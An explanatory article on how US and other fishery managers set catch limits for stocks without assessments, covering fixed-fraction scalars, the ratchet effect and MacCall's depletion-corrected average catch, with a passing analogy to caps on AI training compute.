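# Catch rules for fisheries without a stock assessment, and what they suggest for default caps on AI training

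## Why must a catch limit be set for a stock that nobody has assessed?

A catch limit is the largest amount of fish, by weight or number, that a fishery may take from a stock in a year. A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit, such as the widow rockfish off the US west coast. Ideally, managers base the limit on an estimate of how many fish the stock contains and how quickly they replace themselves. Most of the world's stocks have no such estimate. Fisheries scientists call them data-limited, and often the only information about them is a record of past catches. Several countries, including the United States, require limits for these stocks anyway, so scientists have developed simple rules that use whatever information is available. Some rules set the limit at a fixed fraction of past catch, or average past catches and correct for the part that came from shrinking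 the stock, which can't be repeated. Others rely on experts to score the stock, or adjust last year's limit using a single measured signal.

### What a stock assessment estimates

A stock assessment is a model that scientists fit to data to estimate a stock's size and how much a fishery can take from it. The data may come from landings, scientific surveys and biological studies, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Fishery Stock Status Updates*. (NOAA Fisheries, also called the National Marine Fisheries Service, is the federal agency responsible for US ocean fisheries.) Landings data record how much fish the boats brought ashore. Surveys sample the same grounds in the same way every year, so scientists can tell whether the stock is growing or shrinking. Biological studies supply growth rates, lifespans and the age at which fish start to breed.

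The model then estimates a stock size and a productivity that fit all of this. Suppose boats take 1,000 tonnes and the survey index falls by a tenth. If we ignore births, growth and natural deaths, the stock must have held about 10,000 tonnes before the catch. Without the survey, it could have been almost any size above 1,000 tonnes.

Few stocks are assessed. *Evaluating methods for setting catch limits in data-limited fisheries* (Carruthers, Punt and colleagues, 2014) puts the share at 10 to 50 percent in developed countries and 5 to 20 percent in developing ones. Cost is a large part of the reason. A survey needs ship time and has to run for years before it shows a trend, and a low-value stock rarely justifies the expense. Before the United States required catch limits, its assessment work went almost entirely to high-value stocks that already had ample data, according to *Improving the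 Science and Management of Data-Limited Fisheries* (Newman, Carruthers and colleagues, 2014).

Two crab stocks around Alaska's Pribilof Islands show the difference between an assessed stock and an unassessed one. The National Marine Fisheries Service scores the data for each stock on catch, abundance, composition (the sizes and ages of the animals), life history and ecosystem. Its *Target and target attainment scores of Non-FSSI stocks and stock complexes* (2026) lists the blue king crab, last assessed in 2024, with a 4 for catch and a 3 for abundance. The golden king crab has no assessment. It scores 3 for catch, which meets the agency's target, and zero in the other four categories.

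### The basic quantities, in round numbers

Suppose a stock would weigh 10,000 tonnes if nobody had ever fished it, and about a tenth of its fish die each year of old age, disease and predators. Without fishing, births and growth only replace these deaths, so on average there is no surplus to catch. Fishing creates a surplus by leaving more food and space for the remaining fish. If too few fish remain, they produce little surplus, so the surplus is largest at a stock size between these extremes.

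| Quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Unfished biomass (B0) | Weight of fish the stock would have if nobody had ever fished it | 10,000 tonnes |
| Natural mortality (M) | Yearly rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing | 0.1 |
| Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) | Largest average catch that a fishery can take indefinitely | 500 tonnes a year |
| BMSY | Biomass that produces MSY | 5,000 tonnes |
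| FMSY | Fishing rate that produces MSY | 0.1 |

The last three values come from an old rule of thumb, which the fisheries scientist Alec MacCall sets out before revising it. MacCall (2009), in *Depletion-corrected average catch*, starts from two approximations: BMSY is half of unfished biomass, and FMSY equals natural mortality. Treating the fishing rate as roughly the share of the stock caught in a year, the yield is then

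MSY ≈ 0.5 × M × B0 = 0.5 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 500 tonnes.

MacCall considers both approximations out of date. For most fish, BMSY tends to be less than half of B0, and 40 percent is a useful approximation. FMSY is often lower than M, commonly about 0.8 of it. With those values, the estimated yield for the same stock falls by more than a third, to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 320 tonnes. The examples below keep the simpler figures.

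Each year managers also need an overfishing limit (OFL), the estimated catch at which a fleet would be fishing the stock at exactly FMSY. It depends on how many fish there are now. The invented stock has an overfishing limit of 800 tonnes when it stands at 8,000 tonnes, 500 at 5,000, and 200 at 2,000. Suppose managers know only that boats landed 400 tonnes last year. The boats fished at half of FMSY if the stock stands at 8,000 tonnes, but at twice FMSY if it stands at 2,000. The basic difficulty with every rule that uses catches alone is that the catch record is the same in both cases.

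US law also distinguishes overfishing, which means the yearly rate of catch is too high, from being overfished, which means the stock is too small. The federal guidelines, reprinted in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *National Standard 1* (2017), place the threshold for "overfished" between half of BMSY and BMSY, or 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes in the example. A fleet can stop overfishing within a season, but the stock may stay overfished for years.

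### The 2006 mandate

In 1996 Congress amended the main US fisheries law, the *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act*, which dates from 1976, to require managers to stop overfishing and rebuild overfished stocks. *Calculating Acceptable Biological Catch for Stocks That Have Reliable Catch Data Only* (Berkson, Barbieri and colleagues, 2011) explains that ten years after the amendment most overfished stocks had still not recovered, because management plans had failed to cut fishing enough. Congress responded in 2006 by requiring annual catch limits and measures to hold fisheries to them. The amended Act applied this requirement from fishing year 2010 to fisheries subject to overfishing, and from fishing year 2011 to all others.

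The exceptions are narrow. Species that live for about a year are exempt unless they are subject to overfishing, and stocks under international agreements may be exempt too. Managers can also leave out species that boats neither target nor generally keep, provided fishing does not threaten them. The National Marine Fisheries Service states in *Question and Answers Related To Annual Catch Limits and National Standard 1* that data-poor stocks get no exception, and that where catch records are missing too, managers should start collecting them. More recently, NOAA Fisheries (2021) has said that managers of data-limited stocks may propose an alternative, such as a limit on the rate of fishing instead of the amount of fish, if it still complies with the act.

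The main argument for setting limits on unassessed stocks comes from *Setting Annual Catch Limits for U.S. Fisheries* (Rosenberg, Agnew and colleagues, 2007), which a group of fisheries experts wrote while the agency was preparing its guidelines. They reasoned that because the duty to prevent overfishing covers every stock, including low-value and poorly studied ones, catch limits should too. They would have exempted a stock only if the fishery clearly could not affect it significantly. Exempting stocks for missing data would have left boats free to fish hardest where nobody could detect the damage, and would have given the industry a reason to prefer that stocks stay unassessed.

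The argument is weak in one respect: a limit set without an assessment may be far too high or far too low, and the law provides no way to find out. Berkson and colleagues warn that scientists and managers cannot tell in which direction a new limit is wrong unless someone monitors the fishery and responds to changes. MacCall, who worked for the agency, described the legislation as requiring limits "without regard for adequate supporting data".

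Managers largely met the deadline. NOAA Fisheries acknowledged "a few stragglers" in *Historic Milestone in Fisheries Management Achieved* (2012) but expected every federal fishery to have limits in time for the 2012 season. Managers set most limits without an assessment. Newman and colleagues counted 504 calculations of acceptable catch in 2014. Only 30 percent used conventional data-rich assessments, and another 11 percent used methods with some current information about the stock, such as a survey index. The remaining 59 percent used data-poor methods, which rely on fixed assumptions and usually only a catch history.

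### How many stocks remain unknown

When the mandate was taking effect, the agency's 2009 report to Congress listed 272 stocks or stock complexes (groups of stocks that managers handle together) whose overfishing status was unknown, or whose overfishing threshold was undefined or not applicable. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* lists 522 stocks and complexes at the end of that year, of which 372 had a known overfishing status and 150 did not.

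The fall from 272 to 150 reflects real progress in classifying stocks, but it is a poor measure of progress in assessing them, even setting aside the slightly different categories in the two counts. For many stocks, the agency compares the year's catch with the overfishing limit, which requires no assessment. Where nothing better exists, the federal guidelines let managers use recent average catch as the standard for comparison. A stock can therefore move from "unknown" to "known" because its catch stayed below a number derived from earlier catches.

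Whether a stock is overfished depends on its size, and by the end of 2024 the agency knew the overfished status of only 263 of the 522 stocks, about half. For at least 109 stocks, it had officially determined whether the rate of fishing was too high but not whether too few fish were left. Most of the gaps are among the less important species. Of the stocks that fishermen target most, the agency knew whether overfishing was occurring for 87 percent and whether the stock was overfished for 89 percent.

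### From the overfishing limit to the legal limit

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), eight regional councils and NOAA jointly manage federal fisheries in waters out to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The law divides the work between each council and its scientific and statistical committee so that people with an interest in the catch do not also estimate the size of the stock.

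Scientists begin by estimating the overfishing limit. Because it is an estimate, catching exactly that amount carries an even chance of overfishing. The committee therefore recommends an acceptable biological catch (ABC), which is the overfishing limit minus a deduction for scientific uncertainty. The committee normally follows a formula, called the control rule, that the council has adopted with its advice, and must explain any departure. The council then sets the annual catch limit (ACL), the legal limit, which cannot exceed the ABC but may be lower for economic, social or ecological reasons. Afterwards, the US Secretary of Commerce determines whether overfishing is occurring.

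If the invented stock is at 5,000 tonnes, its overfishing limit is 500 tonnes. One of the agency's example control rules keeps three quarters of that limit. Under that rule, the committee would recommend 375 tonnes, and the council might settle on 350.

The committee judges how uncertain the estimate is, but the council chooses how much risk of overfishing to accept, even though that choice looks scientific. The council can accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted the acceptable biological catch to be below the overfishing limit. The agency's rule allows the two to be equal, though the agency expects the acceptable catch to be lower in most cases, and lower still where the science is weaker.

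An unassessed stock has no estimate of current biomass to multiply by FMSY, and so no reliable overfishing limit. Scientists sometimes use a data-limited rule to produce a substitute, and sometimes record the overfishing limit as unknown and calculate the acceptable biological catch directly. Either way, the council's choice of risk means much less, because in most such cases nobody can say how likely a given catch is to cause overfishing. The National Marine Fisheries Service treats the inability to calculate uncertainty as evidence that uncertainty is high, and asks for a suitably conservative rule. It suggests basing the rule on expert judgment, recent average catch and catch trends.

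A conservative limit can be too low to be useful. A limit of 10 tonnes on the invented stock would certainly be sustainable, but it would waste nearly all of the 500 tonnes a year that the stock could yield. MacCall dismisses such absurdly low limits as impractical. He aims for a moderately high yield that is likely to be sustainable, with a low probability of greatly exceeding MSY, which is a more modest goal than finding the maximum. The size of the excess matters because a limit slightly above MSY does its harm slowly, so monitoring may reveal the mistake in time, whereas a limit at twice MSY could run the stock down before anyone notices. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models depends on an estimate of how far better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for a given capability, and it raises a similar problem when that estimate is missing.

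## How is a limit set as a fixed fraction of past catch?

The simplest way to set a limit without an assessment is to average past catches and multiply the average by a fixed number, called a scalar. With a scalar of 0.75, an average catch of 400 tonnes gives a limit of 300 tonnes. Managers had probably used this method for years before anyone wrote it down. *Technical Guidance On the Use of Precautionary Approaches* (Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues, 1998) sets out the version that US managers usually cite. Scientists at the National Marine Fisheries Service wrote it as advice on how to apply the 1996 amendments. By 2014, according to Newman and colleagues, catch scalars were the most common data-poor method in every US region except the Pacific.

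### The 1998 rule

Scientists first choose a period with no evidence, measured or anecdotal, that the stock was shrinking, and average the catches from those years. Restrepo and colleagues call this average the "recent catch", although the years need not be recent. The scientists then choose the scalar based on whether they judge the stock to be above BMSY, below it, or so small that it counts as overfished.

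| Judged state of the stock | Scalar for the target | Scalar for the limit | Target and limit if the average catch is 400 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above BMSY | 0.75 | 1.00 | 300 and 400 |
| Below BMSY but not overfished | 0.50 | 0.67 | 200 and 268 |
| Overfished | 0.25 | 0.33 | 100 and 132 |

The target is the catch that managers aim for, and the limit is the catch they try not to exceed. The targets were chosen first and then divided by 0.75 to get the limits. Councils that later adopted the rule mostly used the lower figures.

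Judging a stock to be overfished instead of healthy cuts the permitted catch by two thirds, yet nobody has estimated the size of these stocks. The guidance suggests making the judgment by a Delphi approach, in which experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of the others' answers and revise their own. Scientists have since developed scoring schemes for the same purpose. Many councils seem to have skipped the judgment and applied one scalar, such as 0.50 or 0.75, whatever the size of the stock. Berkson and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own discussions, in a group that included members of the scientific committees of seven of the eight councils.

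### Where the 0.75 comes from

The figure comes from a rule for assessed stocks, to fish at 75 percent of FMSY. Restrepo and colleagues checked this rule with a model that tracks a stock by age. They ran it for about 600 combinations of natural mortality, growth, age at maturity and the relationship between the number of adults and the number of young. The long-run catch was at least 94 percent of MSY in every combination, and the stock settled at 25 to 31 percent above BMSY. The catch falls so little because the lower fishing rate leaves more fish to catch. With three quarters of the rate and 1.25 times the biomass, the catch is 0.75 × 1.25, or 94 percent of MSY.

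For stocks with only a catch record, the guidance replaced 75 percent of the fishing rate with 75 percent of the catch. These have different effects. Take the invented stock from the previous section, with its MSY of 500 tonnes, and suppose its yearly surplus follows the simplest curve that fits the figures given there:

surplus = 0.2 × B × (1 − B / 10,000), where B is the biomass in tonnes.

If the fleet fishes at 75 percent of FMSY, it takes 7.5 percent of the stock each year. The stock settles at 6,250 tonnes and yields 469 tonnes a year, 94 percent of MSY. If managers instead fix the catch at 75 percent of MSY, or 375 tonnes a year, a healthy stock settles at 7,500 tonnes, and the fishery gives up 25 percent of MSY instead of 6 percent.

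A fixed catch is also more dangerous when the stock is small. Below 2,500 tonnes this stock produces less than 375 tonnes a year, so a fixed catch of 375 shrinks it every year until it collapses. At 2,000 tonnes, a fleet that takes 7.5 percent of the stock catches only 150 tonnes while the stock produces 320, so it recovers.

The scalars of 0.50 and 0.25 are meant to make up for this. In the rule for assessed stocks, the fishing rate falls in proportion to biomass once the stock is far enough below BMSY, and the three scalars are a rough version of that decline. A council that applies 0.75, the scalar meant for healthy stocks, to every stock therefore drops the part of the rule that protects depleted ones. Restrepo and colleagues did not simulate the three scalars. They also cautioned that the 94 percent result holds only where scientists can estimate FMSY reliably, and they left random variation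 in the stock out of their model.

### Regional rules around 2011

Berkson and colleagues listed the fixed-fraction rules that managers were using when the US catch-limit requirement took effect. The main ones were:

| Manager and stocks | Scalar | Catch it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| North Pacific council, least-known stocks | 0.75 | Average for 1978–1995 |
| Caribbean council | 0.85 | Average for 1999–2005 or 2000–2005, depending on the area |
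| Pacific council, coastal pelagic fish | 0.25 | Average, adjusted for the share of the stock in US waters |
| Pacific council, some groundfish | 0.50 | Average |
| New England council, Atlantic herring and red crab | 1.00 | Recent catch |
| Atlantic tuna commission (ICCAT), white marlin | 0.33 | Landings in 1996 or 1999, whichever were greater |
| ICCAT, blue marlin | 0.50 | Landings in 1996 or 1999, whichever were greater |
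| New Zealand | 0.6 to 1.0 | Average over a period chosen for each stock |

A low scalar sometimes reflects the state of the stock rather than the caution of its managers. ICCAT, which manages tunas and marlins across the Atlantic, used 0.33 for white marlin because boats had been overfishing it heavily. New England's fishery managers used 1.00 for red crab because nothing suggested that the stock had shrunk since the fishery began.

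New Zealand's scalar depends on the biology of the fish instead of the judged state of the stock. The formula, as given in the Ministry of Fisheries' *Operational Guidelines for New Zealand's Harvest Strategy Standard* (2007), is

MCY = c × Yav.

MCY is the maximum constant yield, a catch low enough for the fishery to take every year, good or bad. Yav is the average catch over a suitable period. The factor c is 1.0 for species with natural mortality below 0.05, and falls in steps through 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.6 for species with natural mortality above 0.35. Stocks with high natural mortality have few age groups, so one bad breeding year reduces them by a larger share, and a constant catch has to be low enough for those years. The invented stock has a natural mortality of 0.1, which gives c = 0.9, so an average catch of 400 tonnes gives a limit of 0.9 × 400 = 360 tonnes.

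This formula suits a stock that boats have fished fully but not too hard. It makes no reduction for an overfished stock, and it can permit more catch than a method based on more information would. Where scientists can estimate MSY from a model, the same guidelines set the constant yield at two thirds of MSY, or 333 tonnes for the invented stock. If the only information were a catch record averaging 500 tonnes, the formula would allow 450 tonnes. The ministry acknowledged in 2007 that its methods had not changed since 1992 and needed updating.

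The US North Pacific council's six-tier system, which places the least-known stocks in tier 6, was still in force in March 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The ratio of 0.75 also still appears in some of the region's figures. *Assessment of the Shark Stock Complex in the Bering Sea/Aleutian Islands* (Tribuzio, Matta and colleagues, 2023) lists an overfishing limit of 689 tonnes for 2022 and an acceptable biological catch of 517 tonnes, or 75 percent of that limit. The acceptable catch then fell to 450 tonnes, or 65 percent, while the overfishing limit stayed the same.

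Octopus limits in the same waters still use this ratio but are no longer based on past catch. For each year through 2026, Cronin-Fine, Williams and Aydin (2024), in *Assessment of the Octopus stock complex in the Bering Sea*, give an overfishing limit of 6,080 tonnes and an acceptable catch of 4,560 tonnes, again exactly 75 percent of the limit. Newman and colleagues explain that scientists base these figures on how much octopus Pacific cod eat. Boats had caught only 240 tonnes by November 2024, so a fraction of past catch would have given a far lower limit.

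The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) describes a draft replacement for the Caribbean council's 0.85 rule. For stocks less vulnerable to fishing, the draft multiplies the 75th percentile of past landings (the level that landings exceeded in a quarter of years) by a scalar of up to 3. For more vulnerable stocks, it multiplies the mean by up to 2. The council then reduces the result by about a tenth or more for scientific uncertainty. A lightly fished stock could therefore receive a limit well above any past year's landings, which the 0.85 rule never allowed.

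### Choosing the years and the statistic

The catch figure matters as much as the scalar that multiplies it, though much of the argument over these rules is about the scalar. Berkson and colleagues found that managers had used anything from a single year to 18 years of catches, some of them more than 30 years old. Managers also disagree on how to summarize the years they choose. The Gulf Council's inventory describes a South Atlantic rule for poorly known stocks that uses the third-highest catch from 1999 to 2008 if a larger catch would do no harm. If a larger catch might do harm and boats target the stock, the rule uses the median.

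Suppose a fishery recorded these catches, in tonnes, over ten years: 300, 340, 420, 900, 520, 480, 400, 360, 260, 220.

| Catch statistic | Tonnes | Limit with a scalar of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten years | 420 | 315 |
| Median of all ten years | 380 | 285 |
| 75th percentile | 465 | 349 |
| Third-highest catch | 480 | 360 |
| Mean of the first five years | 496 | 372 |
| Mean of the last five years | 344 | 258 |

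The highest limit is 44 percent above the lowest, though every row uses the same record and the same scalar.

The catch of 900 tonnes in the fourth year accounts for part of the spread. It might reflect a good year for fish, a change in gear or a reporting error. If the extreme values are unreliable, Berkson and colleagues suggest a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest catches. This lowers the mean from 420 to 385 tonnes. If the spike probably reflects a good year but the exact figure is doubtful, scientists can instead replace the extremes with the next-highest and next-lowest catches, which gives a mean of 386 tonnes.

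The decline in the later years is harder to deal with because the right response depends on its cause. If catches fell because there were fewer fish, the early catches were probably too high to last, and the safest choice is to average the recent ones. If catches fell because managers had cut fishing to protect another species, the recent catches understate what the stock can yield, and the early years are a better guide. The catch record alone doesn't show the cause, so scientists also need at least a rough idea of fishing effort, such as the number of active boats.

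New Zealand's guidelines are more specific about the period. It should show no trend in catches or the fishing rate, and preferably last at least half as long as the fish remain in the fishery. For a species that remains in the fishery for 40 years, that means at least 20 years of steady fishing, which few records contain. The ministry also wants scientists who think the official catches are wrong to correct those figures, explain why, and accept the resulting limit instead of adjusting it directly. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a limit could change it without saying which fact they dispute.

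Some of the catch may be missing from the record. Berkson and colleagues point out that managers often treat landings as catch, although boats also discard dead fish at sea. If boats land 300 tonnes and discard another 100, an average of landings understates what the stock has been supporting. The resulting limit will be too strict if managers count discards against it. If they again count only landings, boats can kill more fish than the limit allows without anyone noticing.

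### The ratchet effect

A limit based on past catches also affects the catches that managers will use to calculate the next limit. Suppose a stock is stable and, without a limit, weather and prices would spread yearly catches evenly between 60 and 140 tonnes. Managers set the limit at the mean, 100 tonnes. In half of all years, boats still catch less than that, 80 tonnes on average. In the other half they now stop at 100, so the mean catch falls to 90.

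If managers recalculate the limit from the new catches, they set it at 90 tonnes. Boats then stay below the limit in three years out of eight, catching 75 tonnes on average, and stop at 90 in the other five, so the mean catch falls to about 84. This decline, called the ratchet effect, continues with each recalculation. After ten, the limit is about 70 and still falling towards 60, although the fish stock has not changed.

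A scalar below 1 makes it much worse. With a scalar of 0.75, the first limit in this example is 75 tonnes and the second is 55. Boats could catch more than 55 tonnes even in the worst year, so from then on they reach the limit every year, and each recalculation lowers it by another quarter, to 41 tonnes, then 31, then 23.

As one remedy, Berkson and colleagues propose using an upper percentile of past catches instead of the mean. In the example, the 75th percentile is 120 tonnes. Boats reach that limit in one year out of four, the mean catch falls only from 100 to 97.5 tonnes, and the 75th percentile of the new record is still 120. The ratchet does not disappear entirely, because no catch in the new record can exceed 120 tonnes. If a run of poor years lowers the limit, good years cannot raise it again.

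Fixed reference years prevent the ratchet because later catches never enter the calculation. The North Pacific council's 1978–1995 average works this way, but the limit stays the same even if the stock halves or doubles. New Zealand's guidelines instead advise scientists to leave out years in which a limit held catches down. This works only while enough unrestricted years remain, so over time it becomes much like using fixed years.

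A more generous statistic may allow too much fishing. The Gulf of Mexico council sets the overfishing limit for some unassessed stocks at the mean catch plus two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the catches vary), provided experts judge that landings are small compared with the stock or that somewhat higher landings would be safe. For the ten-year series above, this limit would be about 806 tonnes, nearly twice the mean. Berkson and colleagues doubted whether such a limit would restrain fishing enough to prevent depletion. The limit also rises as the catch record becomes more erratic, even if the cause is poor reporting. New Zealand's formula, by contrast, sets a lower catch for stocks that naturally vary more.

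### The case for and against

The main advantage of a fixed fraction is that it is easy to use and understand. A manager without training in stock assessment can calculate a limit in minutes, a fisherman can check the arithmetic, and the same method works for a crab or a shark. That mattered when councils had to set hundreds of limits by 2011. A limit near past catches also keeps fishing from expanding suddenly on a stock that nobody is monitoring, which is useful even if the limit is wrong.

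Managers adopted the scalars with little evidence to support them. In 2011, thirteen years after the guidance appeared, Berkson and colleagues noted that nobody had evaluated how the scalars performed. In simulation tests published in 2014, rules using only past catches did worse for most kinds of fish than holding fishing at its current level. The US scalars also do not directly account for how quickly a species reproduces. Because none of the 1998 scalars exceeds 1, the limit for a lightly fished stock can never exceed its past catch, however many fish the stock contains.

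These weaknesses would matter less if the rule had been temporary, as its designers intended. Restrepo and colleagues wanted managers to prioritize collecting better data, and Berkson and colleagues describe the method as a short-term fix. But a limit that costs almost nothing to maintain gives managers little reason to pay for a survey, unless the reduction for missing data is large enough for people in the fishery to notice.

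The most serious objection is that the rule assumes a steady state, in which the stock replaces what boats take from it. Steady catches are weak evidence of this. Suppose the invented stock stands at 8,000 tonnes and boats take 600 tonnes a year for ten years. The catch record is flat, but the stock falls to about 6,100 tonnes, so by the end the same catch is a share of the stock about 30 percent larger than at the start. A scalar of 1.00 would allow 600 tonnes a year indefinitely, which is more than the stock can produce in a year at any size. A scalar of 0.75 would allow 450, which a stock of 6,100 tonnes can sustain. If the boats had been taking 700 tonnes, even 0.75 would allow 525, still above the MSY of 500. Holding back a quarter is enough only if past catches exceeded MSY by no more than a third, and managers cannot tell from a catch record whether they did.

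## How does depletion-corrected average catch separate lasting yield from a one-time windfall?

When boats start fishing an untouched stock, part of the catch comes from the stock's yearly surplus. The rest comes from shrinking the stock, and boats can take it only once. MacCall calls this part a windfall. An average of past catches includes the windfall, so it overstates what the fishery can keep taking. Depletion-corrected average catch (DCAC), the formula MacCall published in 2009, estimates the windfall and removes it. The user needs a total of past catches, the natural mortality rate and a rough idea of how far the stock has fallen, but not the size of the stock.

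### Deriving the formula

The calculation is easy when scientists know how much the biomass changed. If boats caught 12,400 tonnes over 20 years while the stock shrank by 6,000 tonnes, those 6,000 tonnes were a one-time windfall and the other 6,400 were surplus production, or 320 tonnes a year. For a data-limited stock, nobody knows how much it shrank, so MacCall measures the windfall in years of sustainable yield instead of tonnes.

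The sustainable yield comes from the updated rule of thumb, which puts BMSY at 40 percent of unfished biomass. If c stands for FMSY divided by M, the yearly yield is

Y = 0.4 × c × M × B0.

The windfall, W, equals the fall in biomass between the first and last years of the catch record. Let D be that fall as a share of unfished biomass:

D = (biomass in first year − biomass in last year) / B0, so W = D × B0.

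Dividing the windfall by the yearly yield gives the windfall ratio:

W / Y = (D × B0) / (0.4 × c × M × B0) = D / (0.4 × c × M).

The windfall and the yearly yield are both proportional to the unknown B0, so it cancels from their ratio. With D at 0.6, c at 0.8 and M at 0.1, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.032, so the windfall equals 18.75 years of yield.

If the stock also produced one year's yield in each of the n years on record, the total catch was Y × (n + W/Y). Rearranging gives the formula:

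sustainable yield = total catch / (n + D / (0.4 × c × M)).

In the example, that is 12,400 / (20 + 18.75) = 320 tonnes, the same answer as before, but calculated without using the biomass. The plain average is 620 tonnes.

If the stock did not change, D is zero and the formula gives the average catch. If the stock grew, D is negative and the sustainable yield is above the average catch, which none of the 1998 scalars allows. DCAC in effect also multiplies the average catch by a scalar, n / (n + W/Y), but this scalar depends on the biology of the fish and the length of the record. Here it is 20 / 38.75, or 0.52. If the same decline had taken 40 years, it would be 0.68, because the windfall would make up a smaller share of the catch.

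This corrects the error that makes a fixed scalar fail when catches are flat. In the earlier invented example, boats catch 700 tonnes a year for ten years, and even a scalar of 0.75 allows too much. The stock falls from 8,000 tonnes to about 5,340, so D is 0.266. With BMSY at half of B0 and c equal to 1, the windfall ratio is 0.266 / (0.5 × 0.1), or 5.3 years. The formula then gives 7,000 / 15.3, or about 457 tonnes a year, which the stock can sustain. To calculate D, though, someone has to know about the decline.

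### Two worked examples

Widow rockfish was a minor catch on the US west coast until the late 1970s, when crews discovered that the fish gather in large schools at night. *Status of widow rockfish stock off the U.S. West Coast in 2025* (Kinneen, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) puts landings at about 1,000 tonnes in 1978 and over 25,000 in 1981. MacCall asked what catch the formula would have given managers in 1988, using the values scientists would have assumed then. That year's assessment had found the stock "at or above" BMSY, so he set D at 0.5.

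His other example is redfish in the Gulf of Maine and on Georges Bank. Boats fished it intensively from the 1930s and had severely depleted it by the 1980s.

| | Widow rockfish, as of 1988 | Redfish, 1934–1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Total catch (tonnes) | 127,000 | 1,010,230 |
| Years | 8 | 55 |
| Average catch (tonnes) | 15,900 | 18,368 |
| M | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| Windfall ratio (years) | 8.3 | 47.5 |
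| Sustainable yield from DCAC (tonnes) | 7,776 | 9,856 |
| MSY from a stock assessment (tonnes) | 9,500 (in 1988) | 8,951 |

For widow rockfish, the windfall ratio is 0.5 / (0.4 × 1 × 0.15) = 8.3 years, and the yield is 127,000 / (8 + 8.3), or about 7,800 tonnes. Just over half of the catch had been windfall. The Pacific council nevertheless set a quota of 12,100 tonnes for 1989, believing this was a suitable reduction. Multiplying average catch by 0.75 would have given almost the same quota, 11,900 tonnes. A year later the assessment found the stock down to BMSY and recommended 7,900 tonnes for 1990, but the council adopted 12,400.

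It is still uncertain whether 7,800 tonnes was right, because estimates of the stock's MSY have changed a great deal. A 2007 estimate was only about 2,000 tonnes. Kinneen and colleagues' draft assessment puts it at 6,526 tonnes, with an interval of 5,062 to 7,990. Taylor and Gertseva provisionally revise that to 6,746 tonnes in *Responses to requests from the PFMC SSC for the January 2026 additional supplemental review*. By that figure, the DCAC estimate was 15 percent too high and the 1989 quota about 80 percent too high.

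Judging by later catches, even the DCAC estimate may have been too high. An earlier draft of the method, MacCall's *Depletion-Adjusted Average Catch* (2007), lists catches averaging about 6,700 tonnes a year from 1989 to 2000, yet managers declared the stock overfished in 2000. The stock had a long run of poor breeding years in the 1990s, which MacCall thinks may also explain the very low MSY estimate of 2007. The formula assumes average production, so it doesn't account for such a run.

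The stock recovered, and the fishery reopened in 2017, which allows another trial of the formula. According to Kinneen and colleagues, boats killed about 78,400 tonnes from 2017 to 2024, or 9,800 a year, while the spawning stock fell from 82 to 55 percent of its unfished level. With D at 0.267, M at 0.122 and c at 1, DCAC gives about 5,800 tonnes, fairly close to the draft assessment's MSY of 6,526. This trial favours the formula because D and M come from the same assessment as the MSY.

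Some reviewers of the redfish assessment doubted that MSY could be as low as 8,951 tonnes when boats had taken more than twice that for nearly two decades. DCAC attributes about 468,000 tonnes of the catch, almost half, to the one-time decline, which makes the low MSY plausible. This is weak confirmation, though, because MacCall took M from the same assessment. With c at 0.6, the value typical of west coast rockfish, the DCAC estimate would be about a quarter lower.

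### From one number to a distribution

None of the inputs is exact, so MacCall advises against relying on a single answer except as a quick approximation. Instead, a computer draws M, c and D at random from ranges that reflect how uncertain they are, calculates the yield, and repeats this 10,000 times. Sorting the results shows how often the yield falls below any given catch.

The spread for M comes from two standard ways of estimating it, one based on growth and water temperature and the other on the age of the oldest fish. Both have a standard error of 0.5 or slightly more on a logarithmic scale, so MacCall uses 0.5. If the central value is 0.15, about two draws in three fall between 0.09 and 0.25. For c he suggests a standard deviation of 0.2. He offers no default for D, because its precision depends on how the user estimated it. In his examples he used standard deviations of 0.15 for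 widow rockfish and 0.01 for redfish, which everyone agreed had been nearly fished out.

| Share of draws below this yield | Widow rockfish, 1988 (tonnes) | Widow rockfish, 1989 (tonnes) | Redfish (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3,708 | 3,545 | 5,374 |
| 20 percent | 5,339 | 4,982 | 7,149 |
| 50 percent | 7,308 | 6,849 | 9,155 |
| 80 percent | 9,438 | 8,820 | 11,164 |
| 95 percent | 11,367 | 10,582 | 12,857 |
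| 99 percent | 13,013 | 12,055 | 14,112 |

The middle 90 percent of the 1988 results cover a factor of three, so the method can't show whether 6,000 or 9,000 tonnes is the better limit. But the results do strongly suggest that the council's quotas were too high. Fewer than one draw in twenty gave a yield as high as the 12,100 tonnes that the council set for 1989, and fewer than one in a hundred gave one as high as the 12,400 that it set for 1990.

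The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because the draws include no error in the catch record or the formula. MacCall cautions that the resulting range may create a false sense of security.

### Which input matters most

The easiest way to see each input's effect is to change one input at a time, by about one standard deviation in each direction, in the 1988 widow rockfish example.

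| Input | Range | Sustainable yield (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.09 to 0.25 | 5,802 to 9,769 |
| D | 0.65 to 0.35 | 6,743 to 9,181 |
| c | 0.8 to 1.2 | 6,896 to 8,498 |

With these spreads, natural mortality (M) affects the estimated yield most. But the spread for D is only appropriate if someone has a reasonable idea of how much the stock has declined. If D is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the yield could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 11,200 tonnes, and D matters more than M.

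An error in the catch total affects the estimate more than an equal percentage error in any other input. If the catch record is 10 percent too high, the estimate is also 10 percent too high. A 10 percent error in M, c or D changes the widow rockfish estimate by only about 5 percent, because these inputs affect the windfall ratio and not the eight years of actual production. They matter less as the record gets longer.

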